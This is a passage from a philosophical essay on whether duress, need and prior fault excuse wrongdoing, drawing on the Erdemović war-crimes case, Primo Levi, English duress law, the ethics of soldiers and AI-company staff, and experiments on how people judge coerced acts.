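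The Act also excludes more than a hundred offences from the defence, among them murder, manslaughter, kidnapping, robbery, blackmail and wounding. Some of the resulting distinctions are odd. A captive forced to pretend to be in love with a widow and take her savings could use the defence, because fraud is not on the list. If his captors then made him threaten to publish her photographs unless she paid, he could not use it, because that is blackmail, even though she might well lose less money and he would be under guard both times.

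Excluding serious violence is easier to defend. One Bangladeshi man told the UN that his captors had ordered him to beat fellow workers. Someone who breaks another captive's arm to avoid a beating inflicts the harm he fears on a person who is just as helpless. He could still plead duress if he feared serious injury, and prosecutors can decide not to charge him. But if he killed the other captive, English law would give him no defence based on the threat.

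### The massacre at Branjevo farm

The soldier in Rosen's example was Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old Bosnian Croat serving as a private in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit received orders to go to a farm near the village of Pilica. *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), a judgment of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), describes how about twenty buses brought unarmed Muslim men and boys to the farm, where the soldiers lined them up in groups of ten and shot them. The killing lasted five hours, and about 1,200 people died. Erdemović believed he had shot about seventy.

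Erdemović said he had refused when he learned what the soldiers were there to do. His commander told him that if he felt sorry for the prisoners, he could hand over his rifle and stand in line with them. He had a wife and a baby son, and was sure the commander meant it. Later the same day, a lieutenant colonel wanted the men to kill about 500 more prisoners in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović refused again, three comrades backed him, and he took no part.

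He confessed before any authority knew of his role. The first trial judges gave him ten years in November 1996. They discounted the threat because he had no independent evidence of it. The appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress, even if proven, is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, according to IWPR, a news service that followed the trials.

Two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, explained their reasons in a joint opinion published by the ICTY. They first looked for an existing rule and found that countries disagree. The criminal codes of France, Germany and many other states allow duress as a defence to any crime, while most English-speaking countries exclude murder. Some codes require the harm done to be proportionate to the harm threatened, which can in practice rule out the defence for killing. In Norway,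 three policemen had taken part in executing a countryman during the German occupation. The court accepted that they would otherwise have been shot alongside him, but refused to call what they did lawful.

The two judges found no common rule, so they relied on the purpose of the laws of war, which is to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Commanders often threaten soldiers who are reluctant to commit atrocities. The judges feared that if a threat gave a soldier complete immunity, commanders could secure immunity for their men by threatening them. They also thought that a soldier must have accepted the risk of a violent death when he took up arms, so we may expect more courage from him than from a civilian.

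Erdemović's strongest argument was that the prisoners would have died whatever he did. If he had refused to shoot, he would have been killed with them and the other soldiers would have shot them anyway. An Italian court had acquitted Masetti on this ground after the Second World War. McDonald and Vohrah objected that the argument rests only on weighing lives and gives strange results. For example, a father who shoots a stranger to save his own child would have no defence if the stranger would otherwise have lived, although hardly any parent would act differently. They concluded that the law should either excuse everyone who does what an ordinary person would do, or excuse nobody who kills the innocent.

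In the leading dissent, *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, Cassese (1997) replied that if no special rule excludes killing, the general rule on duress must apply. That rule has conditions much like the English ones and also requires that the crime not be out of proportion to the threat. Killing will nearly always fail this test, but it may pass if the victims are certain to die anyway, since refusing would then add a death and save nobody. He gave the example of a starved and beaten camp inmate whose captors will gouge out his eyes unless he kills another prisoner, whom they have already beaten nearly to death. He thought the law should not demand martyrdom and then treat people who fall short of it as criminals.

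The two sides were closer on blame than in their votes. McDonald and Vohrah accepted the general principle that someone who commits a crime under a threat to his life is less blameworthy, and said that in some cases he might deserve no punishment. They denied that the law "expects" him to be a hero, because the court can allow for human weakness when sentencing him. Cassese thought this was not enough, because a court that convicts a man is telling him that he should have behaved differently, however light his sentence.

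Cassese is right about what a conviction means. McDonald and Vohrah's fear of giving commanders a way to protect their men may be a good reason for a strict rule, but it doesn't show what Erdemović deserved. Their point about the father does expose a gap in Cassese's position. If we may not demand martyrdom, it is hard to see why we may demand it whenever the sacrifice would save someone. The German code that the tribunal quoted may offer a better answer. Under that code, a person who acts to avert a danger to his life acts wrongfully but "without culpability", unless we could fairly expect him to bear the risk. A court applying that rule could hold that nobody may shoot unarmed prisoners and still ask what it was fair to expect of a private with a rifle pointed at him.

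Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime rather than a crime against humanity. In *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998), new ICTY trial judges accepted that he had faced a real risk of death and had to "kill or be killed". They sentenced him to five years in prison, two fewer than the prosecution and defence had jointly recommended. The judges treated the threat as a reason for leniency, along with his youth, his remorse, his confession and his help in identifying other killers. They held against him the scale of the massacre and the fact that he went on shooting for most of the day, however reluctant he was at first.

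The judges noticed how often he described himself as helpless. He said he had to become a soldier and had to join the Bosnian Serb army "to feed my family". Yet he had taken risks on other occasions, once to help Serb civilians escape and once to stop his companions from killing a former colleague. He had objected alone at the farm, but when he refused to kill at Pilica, three other men supported him. The fact that he refused as soon as he had support is some evidence that fear had kept him firing at the farm, though his refusal may seem to weaken his excuse because it shows that he could disobey an order to kill.

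### Levi's grey zone

In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), the Italian chemist and Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi wrote about prisoners who served their captors. He placed them in a "grey zone" between the people who ran the camps and the prisoners who had no privileges, but he did not think they were all alike. Sweepers, kettle-washers, messengers and interpreters, at the edge of the zone, did small jobs for an extra half-litre of soup and seldom hurt anyone. Kapos, who commanded labour squads, could beat other prisoners as they pleased, sometimes to death. Some prisoners became Kapos to survive, and others because they wanted power.

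The special squads were in the worst position. They were mostly Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to run the crematoria. They kept order among the new arrivals, took the bodies out of the gas chambers, pulled out the gold teeth and burned the dead. After a few months the SS killed each squad and replaced it. Levi records that about 400 Jews from Corfu refused the work in 1944, and that the SS gassed them all immediately.

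Levi asked his readers to think about the squads "with pity and rigor" but to suspend judgement. One reason was that nobody can know how he would act if, after months of hunger, terror and humiliation, he had to choose between the task and death. Levi also distrusted the evidence, because few members of the squads survived and he thought those who did would speak partly to lament what they had lived through and partly to justify themselves. And he believed that the SS had created the squads in part to shift the guilt onto the victims and deprive them even of the comfort of innocence, a plan that outsiders help when they eagerly condemn the squads.

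Levi held that a victim of oppression can still be guilty, sometimes seriously, though he knew of no human court fit to measure the guilt. He wrote that if he had to judge, he would readily absolve those who had taken only a small part under the greatest coercion. That would include the kettle-washer, but not the Kapo who beat people for pleasure. He was also angry at the suggestion that victims and murderers are much the same underneath. He had been a victim and not a murderer, and he thought confusing the two helped the murderers.

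Levi most firmly rejected the claim of former Nazis that they too had acted under compulsion. A member of the special squads had to obey at once or die. An SS man who objected to an order could usually find a way to avoid it, though he might face a slower career, a moderate punishment or, at worst, a transfer to the front. The arms engineer would also risk something like a slower career if he took one of his other job offers. His work is far less terrible than the SS man's, so morality requires less of him, but Levi's comparison gives him little reason to say he has no choice.

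## Does the excuse fail if the worker chose to enter or could leave?

The arms engineer might reply that he can't afford a slower career because his mortgage takes up half his salary, but he chose to buy the house. This is a question of prior fault, meaning a person's responsibility for putting himself in a position where he later had no good option. In criminal law, a defendant can lose the defence of duress because of prior fault.

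### Hasan and the safe

The leading English case is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had a reputation for violence and drug dealing, talked to him about people he had killed, and offered to show him a body in the boot of a car. In January 2000, Hasan said, Sullivan ambushed him outside his home and threatened to harm him and his family unless he stole the contents of a safe in a house Hasan had once visited for the agency. A man who claimed to have a gun drove him there. Hasan broke in with a knife but could not open the safe.

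The trial judge gave the jury four questions about duress. The last was whether Hasan had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to face threats. The jury convicted him, and he received nine years in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because it thought the defence should fail on this ground only if he had foreseen pressure to commit crimes, but the House of Lords restored the conviction.

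Under Lord Bingham's rule, which the law revision site e-lawresources quotes, a person who "voluntarily becomes or remains associated with others engaged in criminal activity" can't plead duress if he knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that they or their associates might coerce him. The rule applies even if he did not foresee that they would make him commit a crime. Bingham reasoned that the law should discourage people from associating with known criminals.

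The American Model Penal Code is easier on defendants. Under its rule, a person loses the defence if he recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable. He is reckless only if he knew of a substantial risk and took it anyway. If he failed to notice a risk he should have noticed, he loses the defence only for crimes a person can commit through negligence.

The two rules could give different results for a man who joined a fraud compound knowing that the work was dishonest but not expecting to be locked in. An English jury would ask whether he ought to have realised that a criminal gang might use force on him, and it could easily decide that he should have. Under the American rule, he would keep his defence to fraud unless he had actually been aware of the danger. A captive who had answered an advertisement for a hotel job would keep the defence under both rules.

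English courts have been strict with people who owe money to criminals. In *Regina v Harmer* (2001), a man who had exposed himself to a drug supplier's violence said he had not foreseen that the supplier might make him commit crimes. The Court of Appeal held that this made no difference. e-lawresources' *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law* lists two earlier cases in which defendants lost the defence because they had run up debts to drug dealers. According to the New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008), the test is whether the defendant could have foreseen a risk of violent threats, whatever business the person making them is in.

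Baroness Hale, one of the five judges in *Hasan*, worried about how far the rule might reach. She thought it fair to deny the defence to people who join criminal gangs, but she did not believe the rule was meant for people, such as some battered wives, who become attached to a violent person for quite different reasons and then find it hard to get away. Most workers in contested industries also took the job for ordinary reasons.

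### Mortgages, school fees and narrow careers

None of these rules applies to the engineer's mortgage, because a bank does not threaten its borrowers with violence. The moral idea behind them might still apply. Aristotle sets a similar condition in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where a man can plead compulsion only if he did not create the circumstances himself.

Bingham's reasoning is much too harsh as a rule about blame when the pressure comes from ordinary commitments. When the engineer signed his mortgage, he knew he would need a good income for the next twenty-five years. Under Bingham's rule, foreseeing that pressure would be enough to count against him, even if he did not foresee what it would lead him to do. The slaughterhouse worker also knew that children would cost money, but she should not lose her excuse because she became a mother. Bingham wanted to keep people away from criminals,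 and there is no similar reason to keep them from having families or buying houses.

For moral blame, the rule that the House of Lords rejected seems better. A person is at fault for later pressure only if he could have foreseen that it would push him towards doing wrong, and took the risk without a good enough reason. So it matters when the engineer took out his mortgage. If he bought his house while he was designing washing machines, and a missile manufacturer later took over the firm, he did nothing wrong by buying it. But if he bought it in his third year at the missile company, when he already had doubts about the work, and chose a house that only a missile company's salary would cover, he can hardly cite the mortgage as his reason for staying.

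An expensive way of life usually creates less pressure, because a family can cancel a holiday more easily than a mortgage. But it tends to grow without anyone deciding on it, as each pay rise goes on something that soon feels normal. The engineer may have spent carelessly without ever thinking that it would tie him to the company. Some of the loss would also fall on people who made none of these choices. If he has to take his daughter out of her school in her exam year, the disruption to her counts even though he was foolish to choose a school he could barely afford.

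People often choose specialised careers at nineteen or twenty, with little idea of where they lead, and their skills narrow over the following decades. Someone who studied physics because he loved it is not at fault if weapons laboratories turn out to be the main employers in his field, but a physicist who turned down several broader jobs at thirty-five because the weapons laboratory offered a bonus is more to blame.

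If a worker's earlier fault removes his excuse altogether, his blame can be far out of proportion to that fault. Suppose two men each borrow too much for a new kitchen. Later, one man's employer asks him to falsify a mileage claim, and the other's asks him to help arm a militia. It would be strange to hold the second man fully responsible for arming the militia just because he overspent on a kitchen.

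We could instead exclude only the hardship that a person culpably brought on himself. Using the earlier formula for responsibility, $R = 1 - N/Q$, suppose for illustration that leaving would cause the engineer 6 units of hardship ($N$) when morality requires him to accept 10 ($Q$). If we count all 6, his $R$ is 0.4. If prior fault removed his excuse completely, $R$ would be 1. Now suppose that 4 of the 6 units come from a loan he took out when he already knew what the job involved. Excluding those gives him an $R$ of 0.8. If half the burden of the loan would fall on his children, we should put 2 units back, which makes his $R$ 0.6. In both cases he keeps part of his excuse.

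### Entering, staying and doing the task

Bingham's phrase "becomes or remains" covers two choices, joining and staying. Workers also make a third kind of choice, which tasks to do, and may have an excuse for one choice but not another. The table applies this to the four workers, assuming that their industries do serious wrong.

| Worker | Entering | Staying | Particular tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
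| Captive who expected a hotel job | No blame | No blame while guards hold him | No blame for fraud that the threats make him commit |
| Slaughterhouse worker | Little blame if she had no other job to go to | More blame once she could get other work | Blame for cruelty that the job does not require |
| Arms engineer | Blame, since he had other offers | More blame as he learns how buyers use the missiles | Most blame for work he volunteers for |
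| AI researcher | Depends on what she knew about the risks | More blame once she thinks the company dangerous, unless staying does enough good | Most blame for reckless projects she could have declined |

A worker can be blameless for entering an industry but culpable for staying, or the reverse. A graduate who joins an AI company in good faith may be blameless at first and culpable three years later, when she has seen more of what it does. A willing recruit to a fraud compound may be culpable for joining but excused for staying once the gang takes his passport. That later excuse does not remove the blame for his decision to join. Similarly, if the engineer resigned tomorrow, he would still be to blame for ten years of missile design, though he would stop adding to that blame.

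### Soldiers who enlist for pay

People who choose to join an army may later come under heavy pressure to fight. In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a threat cannot justify fighting in an unjust war. If someone puts a gun to your head and orders you to fight another person to the death, you do not acquire a right to kill that person. But the threat may excuse you, to a degree roughly proportional to the harm you would suffer by refusing. So a soldier who would be shot for refusing has a much better excuse than one who would spend a year in prison. McMahan adds that many soldiers on the unjust side fight for other reasons, including profit and adventure.

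The just war theorist Michael Walzer takes the opposite view. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* quotes him as saying that personal choice "effectively disappears" once fighting becomes a legal obligation and a patriotic duty. He holds that soldiers are not responsible for the war itself. This is more plausible for conscripts than for volunteers, and all American recruits since 1973 have been volunteers.

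In *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, McMahan (2013) argues that recruits risk becoming instruments of injustice, whether they enlist for a steady income, an education, a chance to serve their country or any other reason. He thinks the risk is substantial because soldiers often lack the facts about a war, their training discourages them from questioning orders, and they can expect punishment if they refuse. Most recruits who trust themselves to refuse an unjust war are therefore deluded. The risk also varies by country, and is higher in the Sudanese army than in the Swedish one.

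This looks like prior fault, because the soldier who faces prison for refusing an order signed up knowing that the army punishes refusal. A rule as strict as the one in *Hasan* would leave him with no excuse, but McMahan does not go that far. In a reply to his critics, he denies thinking that enlisting is always wrong, and says that a soldier can act wrongly without being blameworthy. Most countries need an army, so someone has to take the risk. McMahan would reduce it by giving serving soldiers a legal right to refuse to fight in a particular war. Shannon French, who defends the traditional view, agrees that if soldiers were accountable for an unjust cause, it would be unethical to stop them from opting out. With such a right, a soldier who stayed and fought would have much less of an excuse.

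A school leaver who enlists because he has no other way to support himself may also deserve little blame. But his poverty at eighteen does not settle what he may do at twenty-one, when he has savings and a trade and his unit receives orders for a war he thinks unjust.

Unlike soldiers, civilian employees can usually resign with a few weeks' notice, and nobody will imprison them for it. Their decision to enter therefore commits them to much less, and they bear more responsibility for staying.

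### Jose and Hana

A soldier can also plead that he had a duty to obey. In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2019), Massimo Renzo argued that soldiers sometimes have this duty even when the war is unjust. He and three critics debated the argument in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* in 2025.

In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) restates his view that soldiers have a duty to obey when a legitimate state acting in good faith orders them into a war that is in fact unjust. They may weigh this duty against their reasons for not killing innocent people only if they are justified in believing that the state has made a mistake, and are sufficiently confident of it. In that case, they should usually refuse. How carefully they have to check depends on how likely a mistake is and how grave the injustice would be.

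Thomas Christiano objects that a state has no authority to wage an unjust war, and so cannot give anyone a duty to fight in it. Renzo replies that soldiers would then have to judge every order for themselves, which would defeat the purpose of having an authority. David Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, is more sympathetic, and thinks a legitimate command may sometimes make it permissible to kill someone it would otherwise be wrong to kill. But he asks what a soldier should do if obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilisation, and suggests that the soldier need not pass a special test of confidence before refusing. Renzo answers that soldiers who refused on a suspicion might also refuse to fight a war needed to prevent such a collapse.

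Christopher Kutz (2025), in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, doubts that soldiers will ever reach Renzo's threshold, because a government has an answer to every criticism of its war. He describes Jose, a volunteer from a reasonably just state. Jose knew that people disagreed about the war, but he accepted his government's case for it, and he killed or displaced civilians while obeying the rules of combat. Years later, the government's case turns out to have rested on falsehoods. Kutz thinks Jose had both a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and that neither overrode the other. He imagines Jose meeting Hana, a villager widowed by what he did. Jose can't simply tell her that he was justified at the time and that she should take her complaint to his president.

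Renzo agrees that Jose should feel regret and apologise, and perhaps compensate Hana, but he denies that this makes the choice tragic. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels terrible, although he never faced a dilemma. Renzo also proposes a test for a true dilemma, which is that each side would have a legitimate complaint if the person chose against it. A soldier's fellow citizens have no such complaint if he refuses to kill people he has strong grounds for thinking innocent.

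Renzo's test works for a soldier who is confident that the war is unjust, but Jose lacked that confidence. Hana can complain that he wronged her. If he had refused to fight because of doubts he could not support, his fellow citizens might have had a complaint too. So by that test, Jose may have faced a dilemma after all.

The duty to obey does little to excuse workers. Renzo bases it mainly on the state's role in protecting people from the dangers of life without government, and he denies that a criminal family would acquire a right to obedience by feeding the poor. An arms company has no such right either. An export licence doesn't help the engineer, because the government that issues it permits him to build the missile but does not order him to.

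But Kutz and Renzo agree on something that does apply to workers. Even if Jose was not at fault, he still owes Hana something.

### What an excused worker still owes

Need excuses a worker only for what it makes her do. The slaughterhouse worker may be unable to resign without losing her home, but she could do several other things with far less hardship.

The worker ought to keep looking for other work. Nobody can expect her to write applications every night after a ten-hour shift, but if she goes a year without writing one, the fear of eviction no longer explains why she is still there. She should also avoid making it harder to leave. If she takes out a large loan for a car she could do without, she adds to the financial pressure she will face next year, and this time she knows what work it will keep her doing.

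She may have to refuse the worst tasks. Suppose a supervisor tells her to speed up the line by cutting animals that are still conscious. If he would sack her for refusing, refusing would leave her as badly off as resigning. But the act is worse than her usual work, so she must accept more hardship to avoid it. The same threat of eviction might then excuse her for working on the line but not for cutting conscious animals. Often the supervisor will give the task to someone else if she refuses, and she will lose at most his goodwill.

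Speaking up can carry little risk or ruin a worker, depending on how she does it. Telling an inspector anonymously about the conscious animals is much less risky than accusing the company in a newspaper. If even an anonymous report is too risky, she may still be able to warn a new recruit about what the job involves, or give evidence after she has left.

Finally, she may need to make amends. Jose's case suggests that people can owe an apology for harm they are not to blame for, so a worker with a good excuse may owe one too. Anything more she owes should depend on how much she gained from the work. The arms engineer has earned a comfortable living from missiles and could afford to help the people they injured, while a packer who only just paid her rent has much less to give. Both can show concern without much difficulty. For example, if an injured villager confronts the engineer, he can at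 least avoid citing his mortgage as an excuse.

### Equity and silence at OpenAI

Staff at the leading AI companies can usually leave, though it may cost them a lot of money. Much of their pay is equity, a stake in the company that "vests", meaning that employees earn the right to keep it in stages.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who did not sign within sixty days could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how the company would handle advanced AI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former staff from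 the promise.

By Nozick's test, this was a threat, because the staff had earned the equity and so expected to keep it and were entitled to. The problem was not their fault, because they could not reasonably have foreseen it. The company might argue otherwise, since the paperwork they signed on joining mentioned a "general release", but that term normally means an agreement to drop legal claims, and few people would have read it as a lifelong ban on criticism.

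The threat gave staff a reason to keep quiet but little reason to stay, since anyone willing to sign could leave with the equity. Someone can also be coerced without being in need. An OpenAI researcher who gave in to save $2 million had a serious complaint against the company, whereas the slaughterhouse worker whose bus route failed for lack of passengers was in greater need but had nobody to blame for it. If the researcher's silence concealed a grave danger to the public, she would have had to explain why $2 million mattered more than that danger, and it would not be enough to say that her employer had wronged her.

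### Is forgone wealth ever necessity?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which AI models learn from vast amounts of data. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, so he gave up all his equity there, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to follow his lead.

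Coxon gave up unvested equity, which he had never owned. He left Anthropic with the money and skills he had brought, plus four months' pay. The loss may have been large, but it left him no worse off than before he joined. His example shows that unvested equity alone need not keep anyone in a job, but not that every colleague could leave. He had other equity to fall back on, and some of them may have dependants or insecure visas.

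As with the puzzle of temptation, whether need excuses an AI researcher for staying depends on what she would have if she left. She may say that she is only waiting for her next shares. Suppose she will receive $4 million of equity in equal parts over four years. At the end of each of the first three years, she has received another million but can still gain a million by staying one more year, and companies often grant new shares before the old ones run out. If money not yet earned counted as necessity, a rich employee might never be free to resign, and each raise would strengthen her excuse.

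Some employees with equity can still plead necessity. At some start-ups, employees who leave must quickly decide whether to buy their shares, and buying them can bring a tax bill on gains they can't yet turn into cash. An employee who had already bought shares and owed the tax might need her salary to avoid bankruptcy. Another might be counting on the equity to pay for her father's cancer treatment. They are excused because of the bankruptcy and the cancer, not the wealth they would forgo, and only until they can pay. A researcher who bought a house relying on shares that had not vested has a weaker excuse, since she took on the debt knowing that it would tie her to the company.

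A researcher might also plan to give her shares to charity. If she says that $4 million could save hundreds of lives, she is claiming that staying does more good than harm. We should judge that as a justification, since she is not claiming to need the money.

### Staying to improve the company

Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI, published an open letter in October asking researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He wrote that safety work there was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. But he said he was not judging those who stayed. He accepted that they had "real reasons to continue", since company staff have far more information and resources than the public.

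Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes how the choice looks to former colleagues. Less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. One colleague who has stayed is Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic. He publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than humans would obey its creators.

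If Hubinger's work lowers that risk by more than his presence adds to it, he is right to stay and has nothing to excuse, however much he earns. The argument is weaker for someone who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, because that work makes models more capable, which is what critics think is dangerous. She would have to show that she affects the company's decisions in some other way.

She might do that by organising. A company can easily absorb one resignation, but not a threat to quit by most of its staff. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board that had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, resigned, and he was soon reinstated. The campaign was not about AI safety, but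 it shows how much power staff have when they act together, and they lose that power once they leave. A researcher who stays for this reason should be trying to organise her colleagues and be able to say what she would do if the company refused their demands.

The good she does by staying must also be greater than the good she could do elsewhere. Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He was partly recruiting, so he had an interest in persuading people to leave. But jobs like these offer a researcher both a salary and another way to work on safety, which weakens the pleas that she needs the money and that she does more good by staying.

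The belief that one is doing good from the inside is also convenient for a well-paid person. Bengio admits that he once played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. A researcher can check her motives by asking whether she would stay for half the pay and what evidence would persuade her to leave. If she would leave as soon as her shares vested, she is probably not staying for the influence.

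She would struggle to plead need as a backup to the argument from influence, because a researcher important enough to change a company's plans could almost certainly find another job.

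## Do people in fact blame forced wrongdoers less?

Psychologists have measured how much people blame wrongdoers who act under pressure, while philosophers and judges have mostly discussed how much blame such wrongdoers deserve. Pressure usually reduces blame, but observers also care whether the wrongdoer wanted to do what he did. The worse they think an act was, the less willing they are to say that anyone was forced to do it.

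### The hijacked plane

In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) asked students to judge a man called Bill, who learns on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank in the head, which he does. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death.

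Some students read that the hijackers had four machine guns pointed at Bill and would kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refused to shoot Frank. Others read that troops had surrounded the plane, the hijackers were distracted, and Bill thought he might be able to resist. In half of the stories, Bill had already decided to murder Frank and shot him without reluctance. In the rest, he had decided not to stand in the couple's way and was horrified by the order. A second experiment added a version in which a drug made Bill's arm obey the hijackers while he watched, feeling like a puppet.

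Seventy-two students took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The table shows the average ratings of Bill's responsibility. The ratings for the threats combine both experiments.

| | Bill wanted to kill Frank | Bill did not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker threat, with some chance to resist | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| Machine guns | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Irresistible drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

Another 48 students gave Bill an average responsibility rating of 6.44 when he bought a gun and killed Frank without any hijackers. So the threats reduced how responsible students thought he was. His wishes mattered about as much as the threats. Going by the published test statistics, Bill's wishes account for about 9 per cent of the variation in the first experiment's ratings and the strength of the threat for about 7 per cent, with the other factor left aside in each case. Bill was even rated more responsible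 when he was willing and had machine guns pointed at him than when he was reluctant and had a chance to resist.

Much of this fits Frankfurt's view, since the willing Bill, like Jones, acts on his own earlier decision. But the drug moves Bill's arm whatever he wants, so he is not acting on his decision, and students still rated the willing Bill a point higher than the unwilling one. They may have been blaming him for planning a murder. Only about eight students read each version in that experiment, so chance could account for some of the gap.

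If people judge the fraud compounds in the same way, they will blame a contemptuous captive more than an ashamed one.

### The captain's wife

Bill always commits the same act, so his story can't show whether the badness of an act affects how free it seems. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe (2009) tested this on 52 people at a shopping mall in North Carolina, adapting Aristotle's example of a ship's captain. In one story, the captain saves his ship in a storm by throwing his wife's expensive cargo overboard. In the other, he throws his wife overboard. In both stories, this is the only way to keep the ship from capsizing.

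People then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the captain "was forced" to do it. The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

The same pattern appeared in a scenario where a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug and hospital rules require the doctor to obey. Among 56 people, average agreement that the rules forced him to prescribe it was 4.9 when he knew the drug would cure the patient and 2.9 when he knew it would kill her. Another 60 people rated whether he "did not really have the option" of refusing, and their average ratings were 5.5 and 2.9.

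Phillips and Knobe attribute the results to how people think about the alternatives. Keeping the cargo while the ship goes down would be absurd, so people don't consider it a real option and say the captain was forced. Sparing his wife seems so plainly right that they do consider it a real option, and they conclude that he acted freely. On this explanation, people make a moral judgment before they decide whether someone had a choice, and then use that decision to judge the person's character.

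The stories leave some room for another explanation, which is that some people thought the wrongdoers were in fact under less pressure. A reader may doubt that the captain had to drown his wife to lighten the ship, and wonder why he didn't jump overboard himself. A hospital would presumably find it harder to punish a doctor for refusing to kill a patient than for refusing to cure one.

### He forced them, but they weren't forced

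That explanation can't account for the experiments in Young and Phillips (2011), *The paradox of moral focus*, where people gave different answers about a single event. This time the captain orders a sailor to do the throwing. Some people judged how far the captain forced the sailor, and others judged how far the sailor was forced by the captain, although each implies the other.

When the sailor threw cargo, people were about as willing to say that the captain had forced him as that he had been forced. When he threw passengers, they were more willing to say that the captain had forced him. The effect was modest, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in the answers. The experiment began with 120 people, before the researchers removed repeat participants. The effect was about twice as large in a version with the doctor and his chief. The researchers also tried a story based on real war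 crimes, in which a commander orders soldiers to torture captured rebels. The average rating was 5.54 for the claim that he forced them and 4.53 for the claim that they were forced.

In the last experiment, 56 people rated whether the captain forced the sailor to throw the passengers overboard. Two versions of the story described the same events, but one focused on the captain and the other on the sailor. The average rating was 5.11 for the first version and 3.96 for the second.

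Many people are more consistent when they see both questions. Of the 83 people who answered both, 43 gave the same rating twice, 29 gave a higher rating to "the captain forced the sailor" than to "the sailor was forced", and 11 did the opposite.

An argument about a slaughterhouse could show the same inconsistency. Someone angry with the company may say that it forces desperate people to kill animals, and later, when angry with the workers, say that nobody forced them to work there.

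### How it feels to obey

Workers under orders may also see their own actions differently. This is hard to study by asking them, because anyone who has done harm has a reason to deny feeling responsible. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues therefore used an indirect measure in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016): the perceived delay between a movement and its result, such as a sound. The delay seems shorter to people when they move voluntarily than when someone else moves their hand.

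The volunteers, all women, worked in pairs and took turns harming each other. A woman could press a key to earn 5p, either by taking it from her partner or by giving her partner a painful electric shock. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each key press, and she estimated the delay. In some rounds she chose freely whether to do harm, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do each time.

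In the first experiment, with 58 women, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders. In the second, with 20 women, the averages were 366 and about 425. The second group also rated how responsible they had felt, averaging 87 per cent when they chose, 35 per cent when they obeyed, and 18 per cent when the experimenter pressed their finger down on the key. Orders lengthened the estimates whether or not the woman did any harm, so guilt about a particular shock does not explain the effect.

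Later studies mostly agree. *Only giving orders?*, by the same research group, again found that people who obeyed gave longer time estimates, and found no sign that the people giving orders gained the sense of control that the others lost. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, ran the experiment online with 45 people, using recorded orders and a fictitious victim. Half the participants began with orders, whereas in the original experiment free choice always came first. The average estimates were 348 milliseconds under free choice and 370 under orders, a gap about a third as large as in the first experiment of 2016. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the victim was real.

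It is less clear what the delay measures. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* notes that the delay's relationship to the feeling of control is still disputed. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, civilians and officer cadets gave longer estimates when they disobeyed an order than when they obeyed one. If longer estimates mean less sense of control, participants felt less in control when they defied the experimenter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that obeying takes that feeling away.

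These experiments also test obedience rather than coercion in Nozick's sense, because the experimenter gave orders without threatening anyone. They are some evidence that a person who says "I was only following orders" may be describing how it really felt, but that doesn't make it a good excuse. Caspar and colleagues deny that their findings legitimise the Nuremberg defence, since society can still expect people to resist. If orders do make harm feel less like one's own doing, a worker has reason to distrust that feeling, because it will make it easier to continue doing wrong.

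### Poverty, pay and sympathy

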